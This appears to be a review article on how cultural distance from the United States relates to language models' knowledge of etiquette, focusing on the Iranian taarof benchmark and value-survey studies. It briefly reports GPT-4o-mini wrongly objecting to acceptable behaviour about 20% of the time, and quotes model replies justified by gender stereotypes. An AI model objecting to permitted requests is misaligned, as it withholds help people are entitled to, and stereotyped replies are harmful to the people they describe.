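# Cultural distance and etiquette: how well language models and native, heritage and outsider evaluators know local norms

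## Etiquette, cultural distance and kinds of evaluator

Etiquette is the set of rules for how people should behave towards one another in everyday dealings, such as who sits down first, whether to accept a second helping and how to answer a compliment. Most of these rules are unwritten, and they differ between societies. An etiquette norm is one such rule, shared by the members of a society, that applies in a given situation. In Iran, for example, a taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time" when the ride ends. A foreigner who takes the words literally says thank you and gets out. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and explains that Iranians expect the passenger to protest and insist on paying. The offer is part of taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, in which people often do not mean their offers, refusals and insistence literally.

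Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, advise people on etiquette and draft the messages they send. The models learn from text that over-represents some societies, which raises two questions. Does a model do worse on a society's etiquette the more culturally distant that society is from the people whose text and ratings trained it? And how do people raised in a culture, people of that descent raised elsewhere, and outsiders differ when they apply or judge its norms? To answer either question clearly, one must first settle who trained the model, how to measure cultural distance, and what counts as doing worse.

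### Who trained the model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. People then write sample answers or rate the model's own, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The training community is everyone whose writing or ratings shaped the model.

Outsiders have limited information about what language models are trained on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen AI companies on what they disclose. The average was about 40 points out of 100, and training data was among the subjects on which the companies disclosed least. Two of the index's hundred items are especially relevant here: the mix of languages in the training text, and where the people who produce data for the company live.

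Researchers therefore rely on clues to where a text comes from. The most obvious is its language, but this is a poor guide, because a page in English may come from Lagos or Manila as easily as from Ohio. English was the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, while Spanish, in second place, had 6.0%. Common Crawl, whose monthly copies of the web have been used in many training sets, began a project in December 2024 to correct the overrepresentation of English. A page's web address often does not help either. In a 2025 crawl, Common Crawl counted 42% of page addresses under country endings and 55% under generic endings such as .com, which it notes cannot be mapped to a region.

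The raters' location is a second clue. Raters may affect a model's manners out of proportion to their number, because their ratings help determine which of several plausible replies the model gives. They also follow the developer's written instructions, so a rater in one country may be applying another country's idea of a good answer. The developer's location is the easiest fact to find but probably the least informative, because a company in California can hire raters anywhere. Developers now also train on text written by other models, and it is just as hard to tell which communities those models learned from.

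Most studies avoid these difficulties by using the United States as a stand-in. That is a reasonable guess for an American company's model, but a weaker one for a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, which are Chinese companies.

### Measuring cultural distance

Cultural distance is a measure of how much two populations differ in their beliefs, values or practices. In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (2020), Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues proposed a measure called the cultural fixation index, or CFst. They adapted it from the fixation index in population genetics, which compares how common each gene variant is in two populations. In CFst, survey questions replace locations in the genome, and answers replace gene variants.

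Take a single yes/no question and two groups that count equally. Let p₁ and p₂ be the proportions who say yes in each group, and p the average of the two. Then:

CFst = [ ((p₁ − p)² + (p₂ − p)²) / 2 ] ÷ [ p(1 − p) ]

The numerator is the variance of the group proportions, and the denominator is the variance of the answers pooled across groups. The index is thus the share of the variation in answers that lies between the groups. It equals 0 when both groups say yes equally often, and 1 when everyone in one group says yes and everyone in the other says no.

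If 80% of one group and 20% of the other say yes, the average is 50%, each group lies 0.3 away from it, and the variance is 0.09. Dividing the variance by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 gives an index of 0.36. If the figures are 60% and 50%, the average is 55%, each group lies 0.05 away, and the variance is 0.0025. Dividing that by 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 gives about 0.01. The gap between the groups is six times as wide in the first case, but the index is about 36 times as large because it grows roughly with the square of the gap. Muthukrishna and colleagues warn for a related reason that a value of 0.6 does not mean twice the difference of 0.3.

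Comparing how often people disagree gives the same number. In the 80/20 case, two people drawn at random from the pooled population disagree 50% of the time, while two drawn from the same group disagree 32% of the time. The difference, 0.18, is 36% of 0.5. Muthukrishna and colleagues also give this method, but the variance formula in their accepted manuscript mistakenly divides by the number of groups minus one. With two groups, that would double every value and allow a maximum of 2, although they state a maximum of 1. The formula above divides by the number of groups, so its result matches that of the disagreement method.

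Many survey questions offer more than two answers. For these, the index is a weighted average of the ratios for each option, with each option weighted by its own p(1 − p). Options that nearly everyone or nearly no one picks therefore get little weight. If one group splits 50/30/20 over three options and the other splits 20/30/50, the outer options each score about 0.10, the middle one scores 0, and the whole question scores about 0.07. Before computing the index, the researchers merged answers into at most four categories, since people in some societies choose extreme options more readily than people in others. For instance, "very important" and "rather important" became one answer. As a result, the index does not measure how strongly people hold a view.

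The overall distance between two countries is the average over all questions. Muthukrishna and colleagues used two rounds of the World Values Survey, from 2005 to 2014, with 170,247 respondents in 80 countries. A later re-analysis, *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, recomputed the distances with data from the round that began in 2017. The original figures include these:

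| Society | CFst from the United States | CFst from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Iran | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

These numbers look small partly because of the squaring. If every question were yes/no with answers centred on 50%, Canada's 0.026 would correspond to a split of about 58% against 42%, Iran's 0.150 to 69% against 31%, and Egypt's 0.234 to 74% against 26%. Real questions vary a good deal around such averages.

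The choice of starting point matters. Vietnam is among the societies furthest from the United States but is very close to China, so measuring from one or the other gives opposite predictions about how well a model should handle Vietnamese manners. Switching between English-speaking countries changes much less, since distances from the United States correlate at 0.94 with distances from Canada and at 0.83 with distances from Britain. Two societies about equally far from the United States can still differ from each other. Sweden and Colombia are 0.115 and 0.102 from the United States, but 0.261 from each other.

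### What the index leaves out

CFst is computed from surveys of values, not of manners. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cultural and Psychological Distance*, a guide to the online tool for computing the index, groups the survey questions under politics, group membership, beliefs, social relations, law, finance and sexuality, with a remainder for subjects such as leisure and science. It has no heading for etiquette. Large international surveys have regularly covered contentious matters like abortion. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary conduct in an office or a park has had less attention. Two societies could give similar answers on religion, divorce and trust in strangers but disagree about whether a guest should clear the plate, or they could differ on all three and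 share a custom of refusing a gift before accepting it.

*Expanding the measurement of culture with a sample of two billion humans* measured the distance between countries using the interests of Facebook users, and found a correlation of 0.54 with distance on the World Values Survey. Distance in values therefore carries some information about other parts of culture, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained, and Facebook interests do not measure manners. If a study finds that models do no worse on the etiquette of societies with a high CFst, the models may have coped well with distance, or CFst may have been the wrong measure of distance for etiquette.

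The index also treats a country as one population. When Muthukrishna and colleagues computed distances between regions, the average among the regions of India was 0.11, more than the distance between India and the United States. A question about "Indian etiquette" may therefore have several right answers.

Other measures of cultural distance have weaknesses too. The best known use Geert Hofstede's scores for countries on dimensions such as individualism, which he originally derived from surveys of IBM staff between 1967 and 1973. To turn the scores into a distance, researchers commonly take the squared difference between two countries on each dimension, divide it by the variance of that dimension across countries, and average the results. Because the scores are national averages, they hide how much people within a country disagree. Brazil and Turkey score almost the same on individualism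 (38 and 37), though Brazilians vary far more among themselves than Turks do. Hofstede-based distances from the United States correlate at only 0.41 with CFst. Linguistic distance, which is based on language family trees or lists of shared words, barely correlates with CFst from the United States and hardly separates Australia from Britain or Canada. More recently, *Machine Learning Culture* proposed training a program to tell two countries' survey respondents apart and using its accuracy as the distance.

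Some studies of language models treat cultural distance more simply. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) wrote scenarios in which a visitor comes from the same country as the host, a geographically close one or a far one. Gohari Sadr and colleagues use the term "cultural distance" when they compare Iranians, people of Iranian descent and non-Iranians. Their ranking is based on familiarity with the culture and has no measured distance between ranks, so it can't be put on the same scale as the figures for Canada or Egypt.

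### Native, heritage and outsider evaluators

A native evaluator grew up in the society whose norm is being judged. A heritage evaluator grew up mainly in another society but encountered the culture and its language at home, as a child of Iranian parents in Toronto might. An outsider evaluator had no upbringing in the culture. Studies classify evaluators differently, some by birthplace and others by first language or self-report, so a person who emigrated at nine may count as a native evaluator in one study and a heritage evaluator in another.

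The labels describe upbringing, which does not guarantee knowledge of local norms. A translator who has lived in Tehran for twenty years is an outsider by this definition, but may handle taarof better than a heritage speaker who uses Persian only with a grandmother. Outsiders also differ in how familiar they find a norm. Gohari Sadr and colleagues note that Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also call for initially refusing a gift, so parts of taarof that puzzle a Canadian may be familiar to a participant from China. Natives also disagree with one another. When Borah and colleagues asked people in five countries whether someone should follow a local norm or a personal preference, participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own culture.

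### What counts as doing well

A model can do well or badly on etiquette in three senses, and results in one do not carry over to the others.

The first is resemblance, meaning how close a model's answers are to those of a given population when no society is named. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models how appropriate 150 everyday acts are, such as laughing at a funeral or reading a newspaper on a bus, first without naming a society and then for each of 90 named societies. For three of the models, the answers given without a society were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. They then compared the same answers with survey responses from people in the 90 societies. In this comparison the United States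 ranked between 4th and 24th closest, depending on the model. The models' default answers evidently reflect their own estimates of American norms, which only partly match what Americans report. Someone who made only the first comparison would have concluded that the models share American norms.

Knowing a society's norms is different from following them. An American diplomat can fully understand taarof and still accept a free ride in Chicago. For a model, knowledge means accurately estimating what a named society approves of. Within-society accuracy is how well a model estimates which behaviours one society accepts more than others. Cross-cultural accuracy is how well it estimates which societies accept a given behaviour more than others do. A model could achieve fairly high within-society accuracy with very little local knowledge, because many societies share norms such as laughter being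 more appropriate at a party than at a funeral, but high cross-cultural accuracy requires distinguishing between societies.

Behaving by the norm means giving a reply or advice that fits the local rule when nobody has mentioned the rule. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with some 2,000 taboos from 77 countries and territories. Some questions asked about a taboo directly, for example whether one can give a green hat to a Chinese man, for whom it hints at an unfaithful spouse. Others hid the taboo inside a harmless-looking request. In the results for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B in English, Chinese and Spanish, the model recognised the taboo when asked directly but went along with a breach of it in the hidden version in 49% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and language. Both models are small and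 old by the standards of late 2026, so these figures may not hold for current systems. Some of the apparent knowledge may also have been plain caution, since GPT-4o-mini wrongly objected about 20% of the time in English on matched questions where the behaviour was acceptable.

In the same experiment, the models that He and colleagues compared answered direct questions more accurately about English-speaking countries, Protestant and Catholic Europe and the Confucian societies than about Orthodox Europe and West and South Asia. On hidden questions, several models showed the opposite trend, breaking taboos more often when the society was close to the culture of the prompt's language. For GPT-4o-mini in English, the correlation between distance and violations was −0.47. He and colleagues suggest that models respond more cautiously about cultures that seem foreign to the prompt's language. Whatever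 the cause, a study of knowledge and a study of behaviour could both be right in reporting opposite effects of distance.

Departing from a norm is not always a mistake, either. Borah and colleagues gave models a choice between the local custom and a person's wish. In one example, Indian hosts expect guests to wait before eating, but a guest wants to start while the food is hot. Llama-3.1-8B often chose the wish, and Mistral-7B almost always chose the custom. The researchers treat neither choice as correct. A model that chooses the wish may still have learned the custom.

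Some human evaluators give replies themselves, while others, including the people whose ratings train language models, judge what someone else says or does. In the taarof experiment by Gohari Sadr and colleagues, 33 people read short scenarios and wrote what they would say. The researchers compared their replies with an answer key drawn from academic and cultural sources and reviewed by five native speakers. Native participants did best and non-Iranians worst, but the experiment did not test how well they would judge other people's replies. In the study of everyday norms by Eriksson and colleagues, 25,422 participants acted as judges, rating on a six-point scale how appropriate various acts are.

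A person may be able to judge a reply without being able to write one, or the reverse. A heritage speaker may notice that a reply sounds wrong but not know the Persian phrase that would correct it. Others can guess the expected reply but choose not to give it, as some non-Iranians in the taarof experiment did when it would have felt rude or insincere to them. A writing task therefore measures willingness as well as knowledge. Judging is much easier with an answer key. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues used GPT-4 to mark the models' replies, they gave it the expected behaviour for every scenario, so it only had to check whether each reply matched, which required no knowledge of Iran.

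## The taarof experiment with native, heritage and outsider participants

The taarof experiment by Gohari Sadr and colleagues addresses both questions because language models and native, heritage and outsider participants replied to scenarios from the same set. Heritage speakers scored between the native and outsider groups, and outsiders did about as well as the models. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers built the scenarios, how many people took part and what counted as a correct reply.

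### The scenarios and the answer key

The test, TaarofBench, has 450 short role-play scenarios set in Iran. Each has six parts:

I = {E, Rᵤ, Rₘ, C, U, A_exp}

E is the environment, such as a restaurant or an office. Rᵤ is the role of the user, who speaks first, and Rₘ is the role of the model. C is the background, U is what the user says, and A_exp is the expected behaviour, which serves as the answer key. In one scenario, set in an office, the user is the boss and the model is an employee. The boss gets up to pour coffee and offers the employee a cup. The expected behaviour is to decline at first and accept later. The model sees everything except the expected behaviour and writes the next line of the conversation.

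About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place. For example, if an employee brings a traditional drink from their own culture to a meeting and offers the CEO a taste, refusing is disrespectful according to the answer key. A model therefore can't do well on the whole test by always refusing.

The scenarios cover twelve topics, including gifts, invitations, compliments and paying the bill. In 44% of them, the person replying has to start the ritual, for instance by hesitating before asking a host for something. In 26% they have to recognise a ritual offer and respond properly, and in 31% they have to answer in kind, as when both people insist on paying. Real taarof often takes several turns. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes a guest who refuses food twice and accepts the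 third offer. Every scenario in the experiment ends after one reply, so it can show whether someone knows to refuse but not whether they know when to stop refusing.

For the answer key, the researchers identified 30 types of taarof in 15 academic and cultural references. The references range from work by the anthropologist William Beeman to a master's thesis on Iranian immigrants in Canada and the Cultural Atlas, a website run by the Australian broadcaster SBS. The researchers wrote 150 original scenarios, and GPT-4 produced two variations on each by changing details such as the place and the roles, for a total of 450. (One passage of the paper gives the number of originals as 100, but only 150 fits the total.) The five native reviewers checked both the originals and the variations. Because each original and its two variations have the same expected behaviour, the 450 scenarios provide less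 information than 450 independent ones would. A few also seem out of place in Iran, such as one in which a professor invites students to a Thanksgiving dinner.

GPT-4 marked the models' replies against the key, answering only yes or no. The researchers labelled 50 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 94% of them, but that sample is too small to rule out a bias against particular kinds of reply.

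### Results for the three groups

The human study had 33 participants: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers and 11 non-Iranians. Each wrote replies to 30 scenarios without knowing the specific purpose of the study. The human results are from the standard condition, in which the scenarios were in English and named Iran. Gohari Sadr and colleagues do not say how they decided who was a heritage speaker, or whether GPT-4 or a person marked the human replies.

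| Group | Correct where taarof is called for | Correct where taarof is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Accuracy falls steeply from natives to outsiders in scenarios that call for taarof, but the groups are close together in scenarios where it is out of place. Gohari Sadr and colleagues conclude that recognising when taarof is appropriate takes deeper cultural knowledge than recognising when it isn't. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that someone who knows nothing about Iran, and who always accepts offers and speaks plainly, would be right by habit in most scenarios where taarof is out of place.

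To allow for such habits, we can subtract how often each group used taarof where it doesn't belong from how often they used it where it does. Someone who behaved the same way in every scenario would score zero. If every wrong reply in the right-hand column was a misplaced use of taarof, native speakers used it in 82% of the scenarios that called for it and 9% of those that didn't, a difference of 73 points. On the same assumption, the difference was 47 points for heritage speakers and 24 for non-Iranians. The order of the groups stays the same, and outsiders evidently had some sense of when to hold back from a direct answer.

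Agreement within each group was 88.5% for native speakers and 76.4% for both heritage speakers and non-Iranians. The researchers do not define agreement, but these percentages match 292 and 252 of the 330 replies that each group gave. That would make sense if agreement meant the share of replies that matched the majority's answer in each scenario, whether or not that answer was correct. If so, outsiders agreed with one another as often as heritage speakers did, but only 55% of their replies were correct, compared with 69% for heritage speakers. In at least seven of the 30 scenarios, a majority of outsiders must then have gone against the answer key, which looks more like following a different, shared set of manners than like guessing. By the same arithmetic, a majority of native speakers went against the key in at least two.

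### How certain the gaps are

Each group had only 11 people, and the study reports no margins of error for the human scores, though they can be estimated. If 70% of each person's 30 scenarios had called for taarof, that would be 21, but the published percentages fit exactly if each person answered 20 that called for taarof and 10 that did not. On that split, heritage speakers got 132 of 220 taarof scenarios right (60.0%), and non-Iranians got 93 of 220 (42.3%).

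The 220 replies in a group are not independent, because a person who knows taarof well will tend to do well throughout. The standard error of a group's accuracy, which is the typical size of the error due to chance in who took part, is approximately:

SE = √[ p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) ]

Here p is the group's accuracy, n is the number of replies in the group, m is the number of replies per person, and ρ is the correlation between replies by the same person. The study does not report ρ. If we assume it is 0.1, the second factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the 220 replies are equivalent to about 76 independent ones. For heritage speakers, p(1 − p)/n is 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 220, or 0.00109. Multiplying by 2.9 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points. The standard error is 4.4 points for native speakers and 5.7 for non-Iranians.

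The gap between native and heritage speakers is 21.8 points, with a standard error of 7.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between heritage speakers and non-Iranians is 17.7 points, with a standard error of 8.0 and a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 33 points. Heritage speakers probably do better than non-Iranians, but the advantage could be small.

The second conclusion depends more on the assumed ρ than the first does. If ρ were above about 0.14, the interval for the gap between heritage speakers and outsiders would include zero. A value that high is quite possible, since heritage speakers vary a great deal in how much Persian they heard at home. At ρ = 0.2, the gap between native and heritage speakers would still be 2.4 times its standard error. Where taarof is out of place, the standard errors are 4 to 5 points even at ρ = 0.1, so the differences between groups, which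 are at most 9 points, could easily be due to chance.

These figures account only for chance differences in who took part. The choice of scenarios adds more uncertainty, because a different set of 20 might have been easier or harder for some groups.

The study ranks the groups by familiarity instead of measuring their cultural distance, and it treats all non-Iranians as one group. The 40-point difference between natives and outsiders therefore can't be used to predict how Canadians would do compared with Turks. The study also covers only one custom in one country. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) criticises TaarofBench for this narrowness, since culture includes much more than politeness. That criticism matters less for a study of etiquette, but a test of one country cannot show whether models do worse as cultural distance increases.

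Native speakers departed from the key in 40 of their 220 replies. Some may have made mistakes, and others may have found taarof awkward in English. The key may also be too strict. According to one of its sources, Iranians sometimes reject the ritual at the outset to take pressure off the other person and get a sincere answer. A native speaker who did that would be behaving as Iranians do but could still be marked wrong. Taarof may also differ between generations and regions, but the key has only one expected behaviour per scenario. It therefore makes more sense to compare the other groups with the native speakers' 81.8% than with 100%.

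Participants only wrote replies, so the experiment can't show whether heritage speakers would make good raters of taarof, which a developer might want to know when hiring raters.

### The errors of outsiders and models

The five models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B trained further on Persian text. The original results still appear in 2026 publications, including *TARAZ*, which introduces a test of short-answer questions in Persian, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models*. No one seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models, and current models may do much better.

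Where taarof was called for, the models scored 34% to 42%, which is 40 to 48 percentage points below native speakers. The overall scores, which also include scenarios where taarof was not called for, are less reliable. Gohari Sadr and colleagues report that DeepSeek V3 scored 56.2% overall and 36.6% where taarof was called for. If 70% of the scenarios called for taarof, DeepSeek V3 would have needed an impossible 102% on the rest to reach that overall score.

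The researchers point out that the models did about as well as the non-Iranians, who scored 42.3%. The two groups may still have made different errors, and the study does not compare them scenario by scenario. The human participants also responded to only a small selection of the scenarios, while the models responded to all of them. The examples in the paper suggest that outsiders and models overlapped in some ways and differed in others.

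In one scenario, two friends each want to host the next get-together, and the correct response in the answer key is to keep insisting. One non-Iranian participant suggested taking turns, to avoid seeming rude. Others mistook ritual insistence for aggression. In another scenario, a guest has already refused chocolate, and the host urges them to try just one piece. One participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!", but the respectful response is to accept the piece, even without meaning to eat it.

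The models' most common errors were accepting offers straight away, failing to play down compliments and asking for things too directly. These replies, like those of the outsider who suggested taking turns, would be courteous in many other societies. But the causes may differ, because the outsider had a reason for avoiding the Persian behaviour, while a model might simply produce the reply that is most common in its English training text. None of the model replies in the paper takes offence at a host's insistence.

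Outsiders and models also both explained their behaviour with gender stereotypes. When a woman offered to pay for dinner, one non-Iranian participant replied that, as a gentleman, he would not allow it. GPT-4o, in a similar scenario, explained that men customarily pay for the meal. Under the answer key, the speaker should insist on paying whether the other person is a woman or a man. Claude 3.5 Haiku insisted on staying behind with the camping equipment, saying a woman would not be safe alone, and GPT-4o declined a female colleague's lunch, saying men and women should not share food.

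These replies could count as correct because they were marked only on whether they matched the expected behaviour. Someone who insists on paying out of chivalry can be marked correct on taarof. The scores of outsiders and models may therefore overstate how well they understood the custom.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested the effect of gender with 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the gender of one person. All five models followed the key more often when the user was a woman. GPT-4o did so in 43.6% of cases with a woman and 30.9% with a man, and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 46.4% and 32.7%. Both differences were statistically significant. Some research has found that Iranians use more taarof with women, so the models could partly be reflecting real behaviour. But the key is the same for men and women in these scenarios, and the models' explanations suggest that stereotypes also influenced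 their answers. The models also often assumed that they were men, although the prompts gave them no gender.

Ordinary politeness was a poor guide to taarof. The researchers ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an Intel program that sorts text into four levels of politeness. It classed 84.5% of the replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% did what the key required. For example, when a co-worker offered to share some lunch, Llama 3 thanked them warmly and said it would love to try some. That is polite in English, but the key requires an initial refusal. A developer who relied on a general politeness score would miss the problem. Intel did not design Polite Guard to detect taarof, so the result does not show that the program is faulty.

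### What changed the models' scores

Models were much more accurate where taarof was called for when Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian. Accuracy rose by 33.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 32.0 for DeepSeek V3, 25.2 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 12.8 for Llama 3 and 11.0 for Dorna. DeepSeek V3 went from 36.6% to 68.6%, above the heritage speakers' 60.0%. These two scores are not quite comparable, because the heritage speakers received the scenarios in English and nobody tested people in Persian.

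Iran's cultural distance from the United States is the same whichever language the prompt is in, so the gains from prompting in Persian show that a low score in English does not necessarily mean a model has learned little about a distant society. DeepSeek V3 had learned enough to handle most of these scenarios, but it usually failed to use that knowledge when the prompt was in English and named Iran. Persian also has many set phrases for offers and refusals, which a model may produce by continuing a conversation in the usual way, without being able to state the rule. Either way, a study that tests every country in English might find an effect of distance that is partly due to language.

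The researchers also removed the words "in Iran" from the English scenarios. This made little difference to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, which suggests these three larger models had mostly been giving their usual polite replies. Such replies happened to match the answer key in roughly a third of cases. Llama 3's score fell by 11.7 points and Dorna's by 4.5, so the smaller models had been adjusting their replies somewhat to the country.

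A lower score when the prompt doesn't name the country is not necessarily a failure, since nothing in an English conversation about lunch at the office calls for Iranian manners. Branco and colleagues object more generally to tests that name a country, because people rarely tell a chatbot where they are from. The most realistic test of taarof would be a Persian conversation that does not mention Iran. The translated scenario that Gohari Sadr and colleagues give as an example does mention Iran, so the Persian results may reflect both the language and the country's name.

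Further training on Persian text did not help much. Dorna scored 40.7% with English prompts, about a point below the Llama 3 model it is based on, and was also slightly behind with Persian prompts. Sakhaeirad and colleagues found something similar with a newer pair of models, Llama 3.1 8B and its Persian-trained version, Dorna2. Their test covers 81 Persian customs and superstitions. For each one, the models had to classify two short stories by whether the people in them followed tradition. In one pair, younger relatives either stand up when an elderly aunt enters the room or greet her from their seats.

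Dorna2 correctly accepted 91% of the stories in which people followed the custom, compared with 63% for Llama 3.1. But it correctly rejected only 30% of the violations, compared with 73%. Llama 3.1 therefore accepted proper behaviour 36 percentage points more often than violations, compared with only 21 points for Dorna2. The Persian training had made the model more likely to accept both kinds of story and worse at distinguishing them. Sakhaeirad and colleagues suggest that Persian texts mostly mention traditions approvingly, so a model learns to accept anything that sounds traditional. That is plausible, but they did not examine the training text. They also tested only small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and wrote the questions from their own experience without measuring whether other Iranians agreed with the answers.

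Examples of taarof helped more than Persian text in general. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues put 12 examples in the prompt, one for each topic, Llama 3's accuracy where taarof was called for rose from 37.2% to 57.6%. They then trained the model further on 345 of the scenarios in two ways, keeping the other 105 for testing. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce appropriate replies, raised accuracy to 59.0%, barely more than the 12 examples had. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to make an appropriate reply more likely relative to an inappropriate reply to the same scenario, raised it to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' 81.8%.

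| Llama 3 on the test scenarios | Correct where taarof is called for | Correct where taarof is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| After DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |

The supervised version scored 93.5% on the scenarios it had trained on and 59.0% on new ones. Much of what it learned therefore did not carry over. The researchers kept each original scenario and its variations together when they divided the scenarios into training and test sets, which makes the test scores more trustworthy. However, the test set is small, with 78 scenarios that call for taarof and 27 that don't.

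The DPO version was also less like a native speaker than the 79.5% suggests. It was worse at leaving taarof out where it didn't belong, getting only 70.4% of those scenarios right. Every human group scored higher, although on different scenarios. If the model's errors there were misplaced taarof, it used taarof 50 percentage points more often where it belonged than where it didn't. That difference was close to zero before training. The heritage speakers' difference was about the same, at 47 points, and the native speakers' was much larger, at 73.

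GPT-4 wrote two-thirds of the scenarios, supplied some of the training replies and marked the results, so some of the trained models' gain may come from learning what GPT-4 would accept rather than learning Iranian manners. Some of the paper's examples of replies that GPT-4 marked as appropriate are odd. In one, two friends are buying popcorn at a cinema, and the DPO version insists on paying because the friend is "a guest in our home".

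## Value surveys and distance from the United States

Testing whether models do worse as cultural distance from the United States increases requires data from many countries, and surveys of values are a large source of it. Researchers usually ask a model the survey questions, measure how closely its answers match each country's average answers, and check whether the match weakens as distance increases.

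### Answers with no country named

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues asked GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, questions from the World Values Survey on subjects such as religion, trust, politics and the family. They asked each question 1,000 times and compared the answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. After they cleaned the data, 262 variables remained.

For each nation, the researchers correlated GPT's answers with the average human answers across all the variables. A high correlation means that GPT gave high ratings to the same things as people in that nation did. They then compared this similarity score with CFst from the United States for the 49 nations where it was available. The correlation was −0.70, so GPT's answers tended to match a nation less well the culturally further it was from the United States. With 49 nations, the 95% confidence interval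 runs from about −0.82 to −0.52. The relationship also held when the researchers allowed for neighbouring countries' tendency to resemble each other.

The prompts named no country, so this finding is about how closely the answers resemble those of people in each country. An average American's answers to the same survey would also match Canada's better than Egypt's. The match would fall with distance from the United States almost by definition, because CFst also comes from World Values Survey answers. This would not show that the person knew nothing about Egypt.

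Distance may not even be the best explanation of the resemblance. Similarity to GPT had a correlation of 0.85 with the United Nations' Human Development Index, 0.85 with income per person (on a logarithmic scale) and 0.69 with the share of people who use the internet. Rich and well-connected countries also tend to be culturally closer to the United States, so these are rival explanations of much the same pattern. Atari and colleagues tested them one at a time. How much of the distance effect would remain after accounting for development depends on how strongly the two are related. Suppose that CFst and the development index have a correlation of −0.6, and that all the correlations cover the same nations. The partial correlation between distance and similarity, with development held constant, would then be:

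[−0.70 − (0.85 × −0.6)] ÷ √[(1 − 0.85²)(1 − 0.6²)] ≈ −0.45

If CFst and development had a correlation of −0.82, almost nothing would remain of the distance effect.

The United States may also not be the right place to measure from. In the survey data, GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group including Canada, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. They were furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. But when Atari and colleagues broke the answers down into their main statistical components, GPT lay outside the human range on two of the first twenty. Its answers were not typical of any country, including the United States.

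In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) found that OpenAI models' answers tended to be closer to those of northern European countries than to those of the United States. They told five models to answer ten survey questions as an average human being, including whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. These answers can be placed on a two-dimensional map of cultural values. One dimension runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity, and the other runs from traditional to secular values. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, Norway and Denmark, and GPT-4 to Australia, Iceland and New Zealand. The United States was not among the three closest countries for any of the four models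 for which Tao and colleagues list them.

Sweden is as far from the United States as Japan is on the CFst measure of cultural distance, so "American" is a poor description of a model that answers like a Swede. Tao and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including English prompts, the mix of training text and the values of the developer's staff. Raters may also have pushed the models towards more tolerant and secular answers than most Americans give.

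### What people in nine countries consider important

*Cultural Authenticity* (van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) also measures distance with CFst, but tests whether models emphasise the same parts of a culture as the people who live in it. It uses a survey that asked people in Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea which artefacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. A language model sorted the answers into categories such as cuisine, architecture, religious rituals and social customs. A country's profile is the share of its answers in each category.

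The researchers then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku to describe each country, using 85 differently worded prompts and five replies to each, and computed a profile for each model from the categories its replies mentioned. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the match between the model's profile and the country's fell as CFst from the United States rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant trend. Because the prompts named the country, this is closer to a test of knowledge than *Which Humans?* was.

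Nine countries are very few for such a test, however. With nine points, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even a correlation of −0.70, the same as in *Which Humans?*, would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.93 to −0.07. If the true correlation were −0.5, a study of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The lack of a trend for Gemini therefore doesn't show that Gemini is free of the problem, and one unusual country could have produced the trends for the other two. Van Liemt and colleagues show the trends in a chart but don't give figures for the correlations or significance levels.

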